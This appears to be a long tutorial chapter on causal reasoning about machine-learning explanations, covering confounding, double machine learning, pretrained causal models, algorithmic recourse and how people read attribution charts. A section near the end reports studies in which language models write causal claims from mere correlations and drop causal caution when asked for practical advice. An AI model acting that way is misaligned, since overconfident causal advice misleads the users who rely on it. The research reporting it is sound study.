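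Small prediction errors have little effect on the estimate from double machine learning. If an analyst instead fits one regression for the score and regularisation shrinks motivation's coefficient by 10%, from 0.8 to 0.72, the estimated effect of study time rises to 0.54. If both predictions in double machine learning are 10% too small, the estimate is only 0.508, because the two errors multiply. But if both predictions are 50% too small, the estimate is 0.66.

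In *Pragmatic Deeply Debiased ML*, Chernozhukov and Shi (2026) study the bias that remains when both models miss the same pattern. They estimated how eligibility for a 401(k), an American retirement savings plan, affects households' financial assets. Correcting for shared mistakes raised the estimate by $1,849 when both models were linear, but changed it by only $54 when they were random forests. Flexible models don't guarantee reliable results, however. In one simulated setting with boosted trees, 95% confidence intervals contained the true effect in only 84.5% of runs.

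### Results on the renewal data

Dillon and colleagues used this procedure to test whether ad spend has an effect. They adjusted for the other seven features, which include both of ad spend's confounders, and found no evidence of an effect (p = 0.85).

Advertising may still affect renewal despite a p-value that high. Usage and upgrades determine ad spend almost completely, so a good model in step 1 leaves residuals with a standard deviation of only about 0.014. With 10,000 customers, the standard error of the effect would then be about 0.3 per unit of ad spend. If an extra unit, which is more than the company spends on a typical customer, raised the chance of renewal by 30 percentage points, the test would usually miss it. An analyst should therefore report the confidence interval as well as the p-value.

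Discounts have a small positive true effect, but the same procedure gives a large negative estimate because it can't adjust for product need. Monthly usage and reported bugs contain some information about need, but not enough to block the back-door path through it. The calculation produces no warning, and data on more customers would make the estimate more precise without removing the bias.

### Adjusting for too much

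Sales calls affect the outcome partly through interactions, so adjusting for interactions breaks the first back-door condition and removes that part of the effect from the estimate.

In the program's formulas, one more call adds about 0.27 to the log-odds of renewing, which is the logarithm of the chance of renewing divided by the chance of not renewing. Of this, 0.035 is direct, 0.105 comes through an extra interaction and about 0.126 comes from increasing the customer's need for the product. Holding interactions fixed removes about 40% of the total. Holding usage, discounts and reported bugs fixed as well would hide some of the rest, because all three depend on need.

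Dillon and colleagues recommend leaving interactions out. When they trained a model on sales calls alone, its curve agreed better with the true effect. This works because nothing in the simulation affects who gets a call. In a real company, staff probably call some kinds of customer more than others, and the analyst would have to adjust for whatever guides that choice.

When it is unclear whether a variable is a confounder or a mediator, Dillon and colleagues generally consider it safer to adjust, because unnecessary adjustment tends to hide or split real effects, whereas too little tends to produce effects that do not exist. Colliders, such as the glucose reading in the diabetes example, are an exception. It is usually better to adjust only for variables that took their values before the feature did, although these can still include a collider such as X₄.

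### How strong would a hidden confounder have to be?

Nobody can test from the table alone whether a confounder is missing, but an analyst can calculate how strong one would have to be to change the conclusion. Jung, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *What You Observe Determines How You Identify Causal Effects*, write the difference in average outcome between treated and untreated people as the true effect plus

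$$\text{bias} = \gamma\,\bigl(E[U \mid \text{treated}] - E[U \mid \text{untreated}]\bigr),$$

where U is the hidden confounder and γ is the effect of one unit of U on the outcome. Everybody in the comparison has the same measured features, and γ is the same with and without treatment.

We can try this on discounts by simplifying the renewal program to two equally common kinds of customer. Keen customers are at +1 on the need scale and reluctant ones are at −1. A customer at 0 would have an even chance of renewing. A discount counts as large if it exceeds 25%. Under the program's formulas, 38% of customers with large discounts renew, compared with 62% of the others, a gap of −25 points.

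An analyst who can't see need might ask what kind of yes-or-no confounder could produce the whole gap. The share of people with the confounder must differ between the groups, and the confounder must affect renewal:

| Difference in share between the groups | Effect on renewal needed to explain the gap |
|---|---|
| 20 points | Over 100 points, which is impossible |
| 30 points | 83 points |
| 46 points | 54 points |
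| 60 points | 41 points |
| 80 points | 31 points |

Product need is strong enough to explain why large discounts appear to reduce renewal. Keen customers make up 73% of those with small discounts and 27% of those with large ones, a difference of 46 points. Being keen raises the chance of renewal by slightly more than 55 points. This biases the estimated effect of a large discount by −25.6 points, so the true effect is about +0.8 points.

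Analysts often judge whether a hidden confounder is plausible by comparing it with a measured feature, but here that comparison would be falsely reassuring. About 55% of customers with small discounts use the product on more than half of all days, compared with 45% of those with large discounts. Among customers with the same size of discount, these heavy users renew about 14 points more often. Usage could therefore explain about 1.5 of the 25 points. A hidden confounder would have to be about 16 times as strong to explain all 25, which seems implausible from the usage figures alone but not once you know how the sales staff set discounts.

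The 95% interval around the gap accounts for sampling error but not hidden confounding. With 10,000 customers, it extends only about two points either way. Chernozhukov and Shi also offer a sensitivity analysis, but theirs allows for errors in the two prediction models. In the setting with 84.5% coverage, a 2% allowance raised coverage to 95.5%. That allowance would not correct the estimate for discounts.

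### Experiments and other sources of randomness

If a plausible confounder could explain away the estimate and nobody can measure it, the analyst needs variation in the feature that the confounder did not cause. The company could give large discounts to randomly chosen customers, so that need no longer affects who gets one. But it would need about 60,000 customers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.8 points.

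Sometimes a company can't assign a treatment but can encourage it at random. Suppose it emails half of its customers about a discount that anyone may claim. Of those who get the email, 50% claim the discount and 52% renew. Of the others, 10% claim it and 50% renew. The estimated effect is the difference in renewals divided by the difference in claims:

$$\frac{0.52 - 0.50}{0.50 - 0.10} = 0.05.$$

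The email is called an *instrument*. The 5-point estimate applies to customers who claimed the discount because of the email, and it assumes that the email discouraged nobody from claiming. It also assumes that the email affects renewal only through the discount, which would be false if the email reminded people that their subscription was about to expire.

Dillon and colleagues mention two other methods. If a company introduces discounts in different regions at different times, the analyst can compare how renewals change in each region (*difference-in-differences*). This assumes that renewals would have followed the same trend in every region without the discounts. If only customers with monthly revenue above $5,000 qualify for a discount, the analyst can compare those just above and just below the threshold (*regression discontinuity*). That comparison is convincing only if customers can't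 adjust their revenue to qualify.

### Models pretrained to estimate effects

Since 2025, several groups have released models that estimate effects in a new table without further training. In *CausalPFN*, Balazadeh, Kamkari and colleagues (2025) trained one such model on a large collection of simulated problems. For each problem, they took a real or synthetic table, chose some columns as features, and used two others as the average outcomes with and without treatment. They then assigned the treatment at random, with probabilities that depended only on the features. The model learned to predict the true effects, which they knew because they had built the problems.

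This training assumes that there are no hidden confounders, that everyone has some chance of receiving either treatment, and that the treatment is a yes-or-no variable. Balazadeh and colleagues motivate the model with a retailer deciding whether to offer a 10% discount. The assumption of no hidden confounders can easily fail in such a case, as the renewal data show.

They compared CausalPFN with a dozen other methods, including double machine learning with forests, on 310 datasets with known effects. The average errors, as a fraction of the true average effect, were:

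| Datasets | CausalPFN | Double machine learning |
|---|---|---|
| IHDP (child development), 100 versions | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| ACIC 2016 (perinatal records), 10 versions | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| LaLonde CPS (job training), 100 versions | 0.13 | 1.03 |
| LaLonde PSID (job training), 100 versions | 0.22 | 1.05 |

Across 310 datasets, CausalPFN's average rank for estimating average effects was 4.45, compared with 9.60 for double machine learning (lower is better). For effects that vary with people's features, the ranks were 2.30 and 9.83. But 200 of the datasets are versions of two job-training tables, on which double machine learning did slightly worse than always estimating an effect of zero. A simple method that fits one outcome model to treated people and another to untreated people ranked 4.31 for average effects, about the same as CausalPFN.

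CausalPFN's uncertainty estimates were unreliable in an independent test. Mourao, Hajage and colleagues (2026), in *Prior-Data Fitted Networks for Causal Inference*, simulated patients from two medical datasets and supplied all the confounders. With 1,000 patients, CausalPFN's 95% intervals contained the true average effect in 54.3% of simulations based on one dataset and 67.6% of those based on the other. Intervals from back-door adjustment with ordinary logistic regression contained it in about 95% of simulations for both datasets. In the worse case, CausalPFN's coverage fell as the sample grew, because its intervals narrowed while its bias stayed at about 3 percentage points. Balazadeh and colleagues had themselves found that the model was overconfident on data unlike its training data, and proposed a correction. Mourao and colleagues did not test double machine learning.

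Jung and colleagues compared three pretrained causal models on 40 simulated systems, changing only which variables the models were given. None was the most accurate in every case. When all confounders were included, the most accurate method combined TabPFN, a pretrained model for ordinary prediction, with an adjustment formula. Like double machine learning, this formula uses predictions of both treatment and outcome. When Jung and colleagues reversed the confounding without changing the true effect, CausalPFN's estimates still changed considerably. Leaving out a confounder made most methods much less accurate.

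*Foundation Models for Causal Inference via Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2025) introduces CausalFM, which can also use instruments and was the most accurate method in Jung and colleagues' test with an instrument. The user still has to know that a column is a valid instrument. According to *Temporal Causal Prior-Data Fitted Networks for Panel Data with Learned Reliability Signals* (2026), existing models of this type can't warn users when the data do not determine the effect. For now, a pretrained model seems most useful for making the predictions inside an explicit adjustment for confounders chosen by a person.

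### Average effects and individual people

The person reading an explanation usually wants to know what would happen in their own case. An analyst can get closer to this by estimating the effect among people with the same features x,

$$\tau(x) = E[Y(1) - Y(0) \mid X = x],$$

where Y(1) and Y(0) are a person's outcomes with and without the treatment. These effects can differ widely from the overall average. In one of Mourao and colleagues' simulations, chemotherapy lowered the risk of death or recurrence of breast cancer within five years by 10 points on average. In one subgroup it lowered the risk by 71 points, and in another it raised it by 82. Those extremes are true by construction in the simulation, but they come from records of subgroups with only two treated patients and one. They would be very poor evidence about real patients.

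Software can also draw a separate curve for each row, showing how its prediction changes with one feature. Even with a perfect model and no hidden confounders, a person's curve shows only the average outcome for people who share their other features, which may differ from what would happen to that person.

Suppose a perfect experiment shows that, among customers with identical features, 50% renew without a discount and 52% with one. The data would be the same whether the discount persuaded 2% of them and put off nobody, or persuaded 27% and put off 25%, perhaps because a sudden offer made the product seem overpriced.

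## Telling a person what to change

A manager can often act on an average effect, but someone refused a loan, a job or a benefit wants to know what to do in their own case. Advice on how to get a better decision from a model is called *recourse*. A counterfactual explanation looks like recourse because it describes inputs that the model would have accepted. The experiments on salaries and office plants suggest that people do read such explanations as advice.

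### A loan that depends on salary and savings

Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, describe a bank that calculates

score = salary + 5 × bank balance

and lends to anyone who scores at least $225,000. An applicant with a salary of $75,000 and a balance of $25,000 scores $200,000, so the bank refuses. A counterfactual explanation might tell the applicant that a salary of $100,000 or a balance of $30,000 would have been enough.

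Both statements are true of the model, but they treat salary and balance as unconnected. In this example people save 30% of their salary, so balance = 0.3 × salary + U, where U stands for everything else that affects the balance. To find out what a raise would do for this applicant, the analyst takes three steps:

1. Work out U from the recorded values: 25,000 − 0.3 × 75,000 = 2,500.
2. Set the salary to a new value, such as $85,000, and keep U the same.
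3. Recalculate the balance, 0.3 × 85,000 + 2,500 = 28,000, and then the score, 85,000 + 5 × 28,000 = 225,000.

A raise of $10,000 is therefore enough. Each extra dollar of salary adds $2.50 to the score, $1 directly and $1.50 through the balance, so the recommended raise to $100,000 is two and a half times as large as necessary. *Causal recourse* avoids this by searching for the action that requires the least effort, taking into account its effects on other features, instead of the nearest acceptable inputs.

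Whether the raise also takes less effort than saving another $5,000 depends on how one measures effort. Karimi and colleagues divide each change by the feature's range in the data. By that measure, the extra savings take about twice as much effort as the raise, though many applicants would disagree.

The ordinary advice is too demanding here, but it is safe. Suppose salary and balance are correlated only because older people have more of both. A raise to $85,000 would then leave the balance at $25,000 and the score at $210,000, so the bank would refuse again, while either piece of ordinary advice would still work.

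Advice about what to change fails when following it has an unwelcome side effect. In *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019) consider a lender that looks at income and length of employment. Suppose the lender gives one point for each $1,000 of income and five for each year in the present job, and requires 100 points. An applicant who earns $70,000 after four years has 90 points and is told that an income of $80,000 would have been enough. Moving to a new job that pays $80,000 would reset the years to zero and lower the score to 80. Staying another year and getting a raise to $75,000 would bring it to 100.

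Karimi and colleagues also compared ordinary and causal advice on German credit records. For a 32-year-old man who wanted to borrow $1,938, the ordinary advice was to wait six years. The causal advice was to wait one year and borrow $800 less, which would also shorten the repayment period from 24 months to 22. Across 50 refused applicants, the ordinary advice required 39% more effort on average when the model was a logistic regression and 65% more when it was a decision tree. The causal advice could not have required more effort than the ordinary advice, because the causal search includes the ordinary actions and the researchers treated its fitted equations as true. The size of the difference depends on those equations and on how effort is measured.

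### Features are not actions

A person told to "increase income" could change jobs, ask for a raise or work longer hours, and each of these would affect other features differently. Some features, such as race, can't change. Others, such as a credit score, change only when something else does, so Karimi and colleagues' search method takes such changes into account but doesn't recommend them directly.

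Barocas and colleagues argue that such advice depends on several assumptions that its providers rarely justify. One is that the training data can supply a common scale for effort. A year of employment might equal $5,000 of income in one lender's data and $10,000 in a competitor's. The two lenders could then give the same person different advice, although neither knows what is hard for that person.

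Another assumption is that the decision is unconnected to the rest of the person's life. An applicant who plans to change jobs for better health insurance is unlikely to keep their current job just to get a loan. If the explanation mentions only income and debt, the applicant may not know that changing jobs would hurt the application, so useful advice has to include what *not* to change.

A change may also help only up to a point. If a model scores people who have spent two to four years in their job above those who have stayed longer, an applicant told to stay longer could stay past four years and lower their score. Loans also differ in interest rate, so a lender that explains how to qualify for an expensive loan may leave the applicant unaware that a cheaper one was possible. The lender has a financial reason to do this.

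The lender could ask for more information about the applicant's life, but Barocas and colleagues object that this would invade the applicant's privacy in the name of respecting their autonomy. Wachter and colleagues suggest offering several counterfactuals so that people can choose what suits them, but each additional one reveals more of a model that the lender may want to keep secret.

### When the causal model is uncertain

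The calculation for the loan applicant used an exact equation for savings, which nobody has in practice. Karimi, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2020) prove in *Algorithmic recourse under imperfect causal knowledge* that if an action affects other features, an analyst generally can't guarantee its result without knowing the true equations. Even a randomised experiment doesn't help, because different equations can give all the same averages but different results for one person.

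Two methods have been proposed for giving advice that will probably work. One averages over many equations that fit the data, assuming that normally distributed noise is added to each feature. The model's average output after the recommended action must then exceed the threshold by a safety margin that grows with the uncertainty.

The second method requires no assumption about the form of the equations. It uses the average result among people who share every feature that the action can't affect. The loan example has no such features, so the estimate doesn't account for the applicant having saved $2,500 more than is typical. People who earn $85,000 have an average balance of $25,500 and an average score of only $212,500. The recommended salary would rise to $90,000, at which half of people qualify. In the simulated data, where U has a standard deviation of $2,500, a 90% chance of qualifying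 would require a salary of about $96,400.

Circumstances can also change before the person applies again. The three-step calculation assumes that U is still $2,500 after the raise, but an unexpected bill could use up those savings. *Causal Algorithmic Recourse* (2026) allows for such changes and proposes learning the effects of actions partly from records of people who have followed advice.

Both of the 2020 methods need a known causal graph. Li, Sinnott and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Recourse under Causal Graph Ambiguity*, ask what to recommend when several graphs fit the data equally well. In their mortgage example, the data can't show whether savings reduce debt or debt prevents saving. The easiest action under either graph fails under the other, but changing both savings and debt works under both and takes slightly more effort.

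Their stricter method recommends only actions that work under every candidate graph. The other accepts an action that works under a chosen share of them. In simulations with 20 features in a chain, 20 graphs fitted the data, and the two methods gave these results for 1,000 people:

| An action must work under | People who got advice | People for whom it worked |
|---|---|---|
| All 20 graphs | 341 | 251 |
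| At least 16 of the 20 | 436 | 184 |

The relaxed rule gave advice to 95 more people but helped 67 fewer. All 436 of its recommendations passed a second check on the fitted models, but the true graph was sometimes among those under which a recommended action could fail.

Relaxing the rule helped more when people had few options. In a simulated loan problem with eight candidate graphs, where applicants could not directly increase their savings, the strict method found advice for only 19 of 1,000 people. Requiring success under half of the graphs raised this to 202, and more people succeeded. Li and colleagues recommend stating which graphs an action fails under. They assume there are no hidden confounders, and their tests measure whether the decision changed, not whether the outcome improved.

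### Changing the decision or improving the outcome

The loan applicant could also borrow $5,000 from relatives. This would raise the balance to $30,000 and the bank would approve the loan, but the applicant would be no better able to repay it. König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup (2022), in *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)*, call a changed decision *acceptance* and a changed outcome *improvement*. Acceptance without improvement is *gaming*. In their example, a hospital admits only visitors with a low predicted risk of having Covid. An infected visitor who takes cough drops may be admitted, but the drops only treat a symptom, which is an effect of the infection, whereas vaccination lowers the risk of having Covid.

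Causal recourse does not prevent gaming, because it considers how features affect each other but still aims at the prediction. The difference shows in a simulation in which an employer predicts programming skill partly from activity on GitHub, a website where programmers share code:

| Method | Looks for the cheapest | Advice to a rejected applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual explanation | Inputs that the model accepts | Post more code changes |
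| Causal recourse | Action after which the model accepts | Post more code changes |
| Improvement-focused recourse | Action that probably makes the outcome good | Get a degree or gain experience |

Improvement-focused recourse requires that the chance of a good outcome after action a,

$$\gamma(a) = P(Y_{\text{after}} = 1 \mid do(a),\, x_{\text{before}}),$$

reach a target such as 95%. Here $x_{\text{before}}$ contains all the person's features before acting. Calculating this requires the full causal equations. If only the graph is known, a second version uses just the features that the action can't affect, and so gives the chance for a group of similar people. Since only causes can change the outcome, the method never recommends acting on a symptom or a GitHub profile.

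Improvement also makes acceptance likely if the model's scores are accurate after the action. Let t be the score needed for acceptance and η the share of people accepted. Accepted people score at most 1 and rejected people at most t, so the average score, which equals γ, is at most η + (1 − η)t. Rearranging gives

$$\eta \ge \frac{\gamma - t}{1 - t}.$$

With γ = 0.95 and t = 0.5, at least 90% are accepted. For the group version, an ordinary model that is accurate before anyone acts stays accurate enough if there are no hidden confounders. The individual version needs a predictor that also uses the person's earlier features and the action.

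König and colleagues tested the methods on four simulated problems. In the three where gaming was possible and easy, counterfactual explanations and causal recourse improved almost nobody's outcome, while improvement-focused recourse did so reliably. In the fourth, every feature was a cause, and causal recourse improved about half of the outcomes because it aimed only for a score of 0.5. The researchers gave the methods correct causal knowledge, so they did not test how improvement-focused recourse performs with a wrong graph or a hidden confounder. That method requires estimating an effect on the outcome, which brings all the usual difficulties of estimating causal effects.

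Improving can take more effort. An applicant who only wants an interview may reasonably prefer posting code, which takes an afternoon, to earning a degree, which takes years. König and colleagues reply that an employer who guarantees to accept changes that don't improve the applicant makes "a binding commitment to misclassification". If there is no guarantee, the model may have changed by the time the applicant reapplies. In their tests, other models fitted to the same data with similar accuracy often rejected people who had followed the ordinary or causal advice, but rarely rejected those who had improved.

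Someone who thinks the decision was wrong needs a different explanation. If a model refuses a visitor because of a spurious association between Covid and country of origin, advice to get vaccinated hides the problem. König and colleagues would also tell this visitor that another country of origin would have lowered the predicted risk. Barocas and colleagues warn that an explanation listing only the easiest changes can hide that a decision depended largely on race.

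### After many people follow the advice

Advice can stop working because people follow it. If thousands of applicants post trivial code changes, GitHub activity no longer indicates skill, and a retrained model will stop using it. *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (König, Fokkema and colleagues, 2025) tested this in several simulations, including one based on real college admissions data. In the admissions simulation, the acceptance rate among people who had followed counterfactual or causal advice fell by nearly 80% after retraining. With improvement-focused advice, the acceptance rate did not change in any of the simulations. The researchers had made effects easier to act on than causes, so the 80% drop shows what can happen but is not an estimate for real admissions.

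Acting on a cause is not always enough either. In one of their examples, 55% of applicants with a degree are qualified, so the model accepts them. It rejects only people with neither a degree nor GitHub activity, all of whom have little ability to work independently, a trait the table does not record. If these people get degrees, only 18% of them become qualified. The model can't distinguish them from other graduates, so once enough of them reapply, the retrained model rejects everyone with a degree. The individual version of improvement-focused recourse would have given the 18% figure in advance, but the group version would have given 55%.

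According to Barocas and colleagues, Wachter and colleagues want the law to treat a counterfactual explanation as a promise that the lender must keep even if the model changes. This would protect applicants who spend months following the advice. It would also require lenders to reward applicants who game the model, unless lenders limited their promises to changes that improve the actual outcome.

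In *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse*, Avasarala, Gupta and colleagues (2026) study what happens when a lender keeps retraining its model while people keep responding to it. They look for a *stable* model, which would not change if retrained on people's responses. On simulated loan data, the model did not settle when it was completely retrained each round and people responded strongly, but smaller updates moved it steadily towards a stable model. On credit card records from Taiwan, complete retraining produced a stable model within a few rounds at every strength of response tested. However, the researchers assumed that the causal graph was known, and they replaced the real outcomes with scores from a fitted model. Reaching a stable model is also too late to help applicants who acted on advice from an earlier one.

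When places are limited, advice can fail even if the model stays the same. Suppose a university admits the 100 applicants with the highest scores and tells everyone else the lowest score that got in. If 50 of the rejected applicants reach that score the next year, the cut-off will probably rise and some of them will miss it again. Jabbari (2026), in *Algorithmic Recourse Under Competition*, proposes accounting for this rise when choosing who gets advice and what score to recommend. In experiments, individual targets could make more of the advice succeed but required more effort, while a common target was generally the better compromise at low and medium success rates. *Your Recourse, My Loss?* (2025) extends the problem to several decision-makers with limited capacity and treats it as a matter of sharing that capacity among everyone who seeks recourse.

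Improvement-focused recourse has the same problem, because its guarantee of acceptance holds only if the threshold stays fixed. Applicants who study harder may become better students and still lose places to others who did the same.

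## Wording, displaying and testing the explanation

An analyst may know that discounts don't drive customers away and still give the manager a chart with a red bar labelled "discount −8". The manager's next decision depends partly on what the chart leaves out and how the surrounding text describes the number.

### How readers fill gaps

Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026), in *Explanation Navigator*, studied what people do when an explanation doesn't contain the information they want. They interviewed nine people without training in machine learning about a neural network that scored applications for a higher credit card limit. An applicant called Alex had scored 31 and needed 50. Participants looked at SHAP values, a counterfactual explanation, and individual conditional expectation (ICE) curves, which show how Alex's score would change if one feature varied while the others stayed the same.

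Participants answered four questions about each explanation, but no explanation could answer all four:

| Question | SHAP values | Counterfactual | ICE curves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which features affected the score most? | Yes | No | No |
| Did a feature's present value help or hurt? | Yes | No | No |
| Would raising the feature raise the score? | No | No | Yes |
| What could Alex change to reach 50? | No | Yes | Yes |

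Participants generally answered correctly when the explanation contained the answer, but rarely noticed when it didn't. Four of the nine thought SHAP values showed which way to change a feature. One reasoned that the features with negative SHAP values were low, so "we need to increase them", but a feature can get a negative SHAP value because it is too high. Seven participants assumed that the features in the counterfactual were the most important ones, and all nine judged importance from the shape of the ICE curves.

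The researchers then showed participants the three explanations side by side, so that every answer was available. Participants tended to keep using the one they found most intuitive, and took any apparent agreement with the others as confirmation. A chatbot that answered questions by showing the appropriate explanation didn't reliably correct them either, and it never told them that their earlier conclusion was unsupported.

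### Stating limits and answering the question

Xuan and colleagues then built a chatbot that tells users when the chart on the screen can't answer their question, explains why, and then shows an explanation that can. A language model interprets the question and words the reply, but ordinary software calculates the numbers, and the researchers wrote the descriptions of what each method can and can't show.

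They tested it online with 316 people, who saw either SHAP values or ICE curves. One group had only the chart and a brief note about what it conveyed. Another could use a restricted chatbot that explained the chart's limits without offering an alternative, and a third had the full version. After practising on two applicants, everyone answered ten questions about two new ones without the chatbot. For six of the ten, the correct answer was "cannot tell from this explanation". The shares of correct answers were:

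| Questions | Chart and note | Limits explained | Limits and alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP, answerable | 67.6% | 79.2% | 80.4% |
| SHAP, unanswerable | 28.7% | 49.7% | 65.7% |
| ICE, unanswerable | 16.4% | 34.3% | 60.6% |

Participants chose "cannot tell" more often, but their scores on the answerable questions rose too, so they had learned to tell the two kinds of question apart. If they had only become more suspicious, they would have done worse on the answerable questions.

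The comparison with the chart-only group probably exaggerates the chatbot's benefit. Both chatbot groups had instructions to find out what the chart could and couldn't show, with sample questions much like those in the test, and they spent over five minutes longer on the study. In the fairer comparison, between the two chatbots, the alternative explanation added 16 points for SHAP and 26 for ICE. The test came straight after practice, so it didn't measure how long the improvement lasts. The study also had no group that read a written list of limits, which most reports could realistically include.

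All ten questions were about the model's score, so the study didn't test beliefs about what makes a person creditworthy. But the conversations suggest what a report should cover. About three quarters of the participants' queries went beyond the chart, and with SHAP values the most common of these were about what to change.

### Explaining why an odd feature predicts

A manager who sees that discounts lower the prediction will want to know why. Qu, Arguello and Wang tested ways of answering such questions in *Why is “Problems” Predictive of Positive Sentiment?* (2024), using models that classified Amazon reviews as positive or negative. In these models, "problems" can be a sign of a positive review, because people write "no more problems". In reviews of car products, "fit" is a sign of a negative review, because customers mostly mention fit when a part doesn't fit.

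The researchers divided 300 people into six groups and showed each person four puzzling words. Participants judged whether each word suggested a positive or negative review, described situations in which someone might use it that way, and decided whether the AI system should treat it as strong evidence. One group had no help. The other groups each saw a pie chart of positive and negative reviews containing the word, 50 sample reviews, a list of typical phrases, or the pie chart with either the reviews or the phrases.

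Without help, participants chose the right sentiment 50% of the time, no better than guessing. The pie chart improved these judgments and made people more willing to accept the word as evidence, but did not make them significantly better at describing valid situations. They also didn't find the system more understandable or trustworthy. The phrases did help people describe valid situations, and the phrases and pie chart together improved all three kinds of answer.

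Every word in the study helped the model, so accepting a word as evidence was always correct. The study therefore can't show whether the same aids would help someone reject a leaked column or a chance correlation. Qu and colleagues warn that numbers alone may persuade people that a model is right without helping them understand why.

For tabular data, the equivalent of the pie chart is a chart of renewal rates by size of discount. It would show the manager that customers with large discounts renew less often, but not why. The equivalent of the phrases is a sentence about how the feature gets its value, such as "Sales staff offer the largest discounts to the customers who seem least interested."

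### When causal diagrams help

An analyst could also show the manager a causal graph. Zheng, Marsh and colleagues (2020), in *How causal information affects decisions*, asked Americans to choose the best advice for someone in a short story, with or without causal information. The shares who chose correctly were:

| Decision | Participants | No causal information | With causal information |
|---|---|---|---|
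| Avoiding weight gain | General public | 88.8% | 80.1% |
| Controlling type 2 diabetes | Without diabetes | 69.9% | 86.6% |
| Controlling type 2 diabetes | With type 2 diabetes | 61.5% | 50.0% |
| Reducing investment risk | General public | 70.3% | 58.0% |

The causal information was a diagram in the first three rows and either a diagram or a text in the last. Text also made decisions about weight worse (82.7%). When the study was repeated with new participants, the diagram again hurt decisions about weight and helped people without diabetes. Confidence changed in the same direction, with the share who felt very confident falling from 83% to 70% for weight and rising from 42% to 69% for diabetes.

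Zheng and colleagues suggest that people struggle to combine a diagram with their existing beliefs about a familiar subject. Participants answered about 81% of questions correctly when the diagrams showed invented systems, such as a conveyor belt with coloured switches. But there is little direct evidence about the effect of experience. The third row compares 8 correct answers out of 13 with 5 out of 10, and causal information worsened investment decisions regardless of experience. Each result also depends on a single question. On a different question about diabetes, a diagram did not significantly help people without the disease.

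Another possible explanation is that the diagram, which included several causes of weight, gave people reasons to choose weaker options. With the diagram, the share who wrongly recommended a weekend walk rose from 9.1% to 14.5%, and the share who wrongly recommended avoiding friends rose from 0.9% to 4.4%.

In *Less is more*, Kleinberg and Marsh (2023) tested diagrams that showed only the causes relevant to one decision. People made better decisions with these small diagrams than with complex diagrams or no diagram. Highlighting the relevant path in a complex diagram also helped, but adding even a little irrelevant information made decisions worse. When participants could choose how much information to see, those who wanted the most complex information, or thought they needed none, did worse.

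The researchers knew the right answer when they decided what to cut, but an analyst often doesn't. For the discount, a small diagram can leave out the regional economy, but it has to keep product need and its arrows to both the discount and renewal. Removing those would leave only the misleading link between the discount and renewal.

Teaching readers about research methods may not be enough to prevent causal mistakes. *Instructing participants about the random assignment of patients to treated and non-treated* (Barreiro, 2025) reports two experiments in which people judged whether a treatment worked when it had no relation to recovery. Half of the participants read that patients were assigned to the treatment at random, and in the second experiment they also read how random assignment rules out other causes. They were just as likely as the other half to see an effect where there was none.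 The data were at least 5.9 times as probable if the instructions made no difference as if they did.

### Choosing verbs

Carro, Gauna Selasco and colleagues (2024), in *Are UFOs Driving Innovation?*, give a useful classification of causal wording, which they used to code news headlines:

| Type of claim | Typical words |
|---|---|
| Correlational | Associated with, linked to, predictor |
| Conditional causal | May, might or probably, together with a causal verb |
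| Direct causal | Drives, leads to, increases, reduces, contributes to |

Three of the researchers coded the headlines and agreed closely, with a Fleiss's kappa of at least 0.80, where 1 is perfect agreement. Their agreement shows that the categories are clear to people who know the scheme, but it doesn't show how an ordinary reader understands "linked to". A manager, for example, may well take it to mean "causes".

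"Contributes to" needs special care because it is the usual verb for attributions. "The discount contributed −8 points to the prediction" is a correct causal statement about the model. If an editor shortens it to "The discount contributed to non-renewal", it becomes an unsupported claim about customers. The safest habit is to always say that the feature contributed to the prediction.

### Text written by language models

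Language models now write much of the text around attributions. Carro and colleagues gave three models 100 abstracts about absurd correlations and asked for a headline for each. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote causal headlines for 34% of the abstracts and GPT-4o mini for 35%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the fewest, at a rate close to the 22% that earlier research found in press releases written by people. All three wrote more causal headlines when the prompt implied the relationship was causal.

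In *Do Large Language Models Show Biases in Causal Learning?*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) gave the same three models lists of patients who recovered equally often with and without a treatment. The models rated the treatments from 0 (ineffective) to 100 (totally effective), and the average ratings ranged from 33 to 76. They didn't rate invented treatments lower than real ones, such as paracetamol for fever.

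Okumura (2026), in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution*, tested four models newer than these: Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7, OpenAI's GPT 5.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each received business scenarios with a correlation but too little evidence to establish a causal effect. Some prompts asked for academic scrutiny and others for practical advice. A reply counted as cautious only if it acknowledged that the evidence was insufficient, named a specific problem such as a confounder, and proposed a further check.

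The models were cautious in 92% to 100% of replies to the academic prompts, but in only 7% to 18% of replies to the practical ones. When the prompt asked for a recommendation or a rationale, just 1 reply in 200 was cautious. The models could evidently recognise the problem, because a one-sentence request to reconsider the judgment in terms of causal relationships restored caution in at least 71% of cases. However, that request strongly hinted at what was missing. The criteria for caution were also strict, so some replies that failed them may have included a brief caveat.

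A manager who pastes a SHAP chart into a chatbot and asks what to do is making the kind of request that produced almost no caution in the scenarios, though those didn't involve attributions.

Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Without Usefulness*, tested texts about SHAP values with language models as the readers. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 wrote explanations of 60 weekly forecasts of a household's electricity use, then acted as judges. In one task they guessed how far off each forecast was. They were right 41.7% of the time with the SHAP values and accuracy figures, and 39.2% when they also had the text. The difference was not significant.

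The text didn't improve accuracy in any of the five tasks. Lukassen and colleagues report that it raised the judges' confidence regardless of its content and made them less likely to flag unreliable forecasts for unusual inputs. In the guessing task, though, most of the rise in confidence came from the SHAP values and accuracy figures, and the text had no significant additional effect. Results from two language models are also weak evidence about people.

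For now, an analyst who uses a language model to write the explanation should first decide the causal role of each feature and give the model those decisions with the numbers. The analyst can then ask the model, in a separate request, to find every causal claim in the draft, and a person can check each one against the evidence.

### One list in three versions

Suppose the renewal model predicts 60% for the average customer and 74% for this one. The SHAP values, in percentage points, are +22 for monthly usage, −8 for the discount, +5 for ad spend, +3 for reported bugs, +1 for sales calls and −9 for the other three features together. (The figures are invented, but the causal roles are those in the simulated renewal data.)

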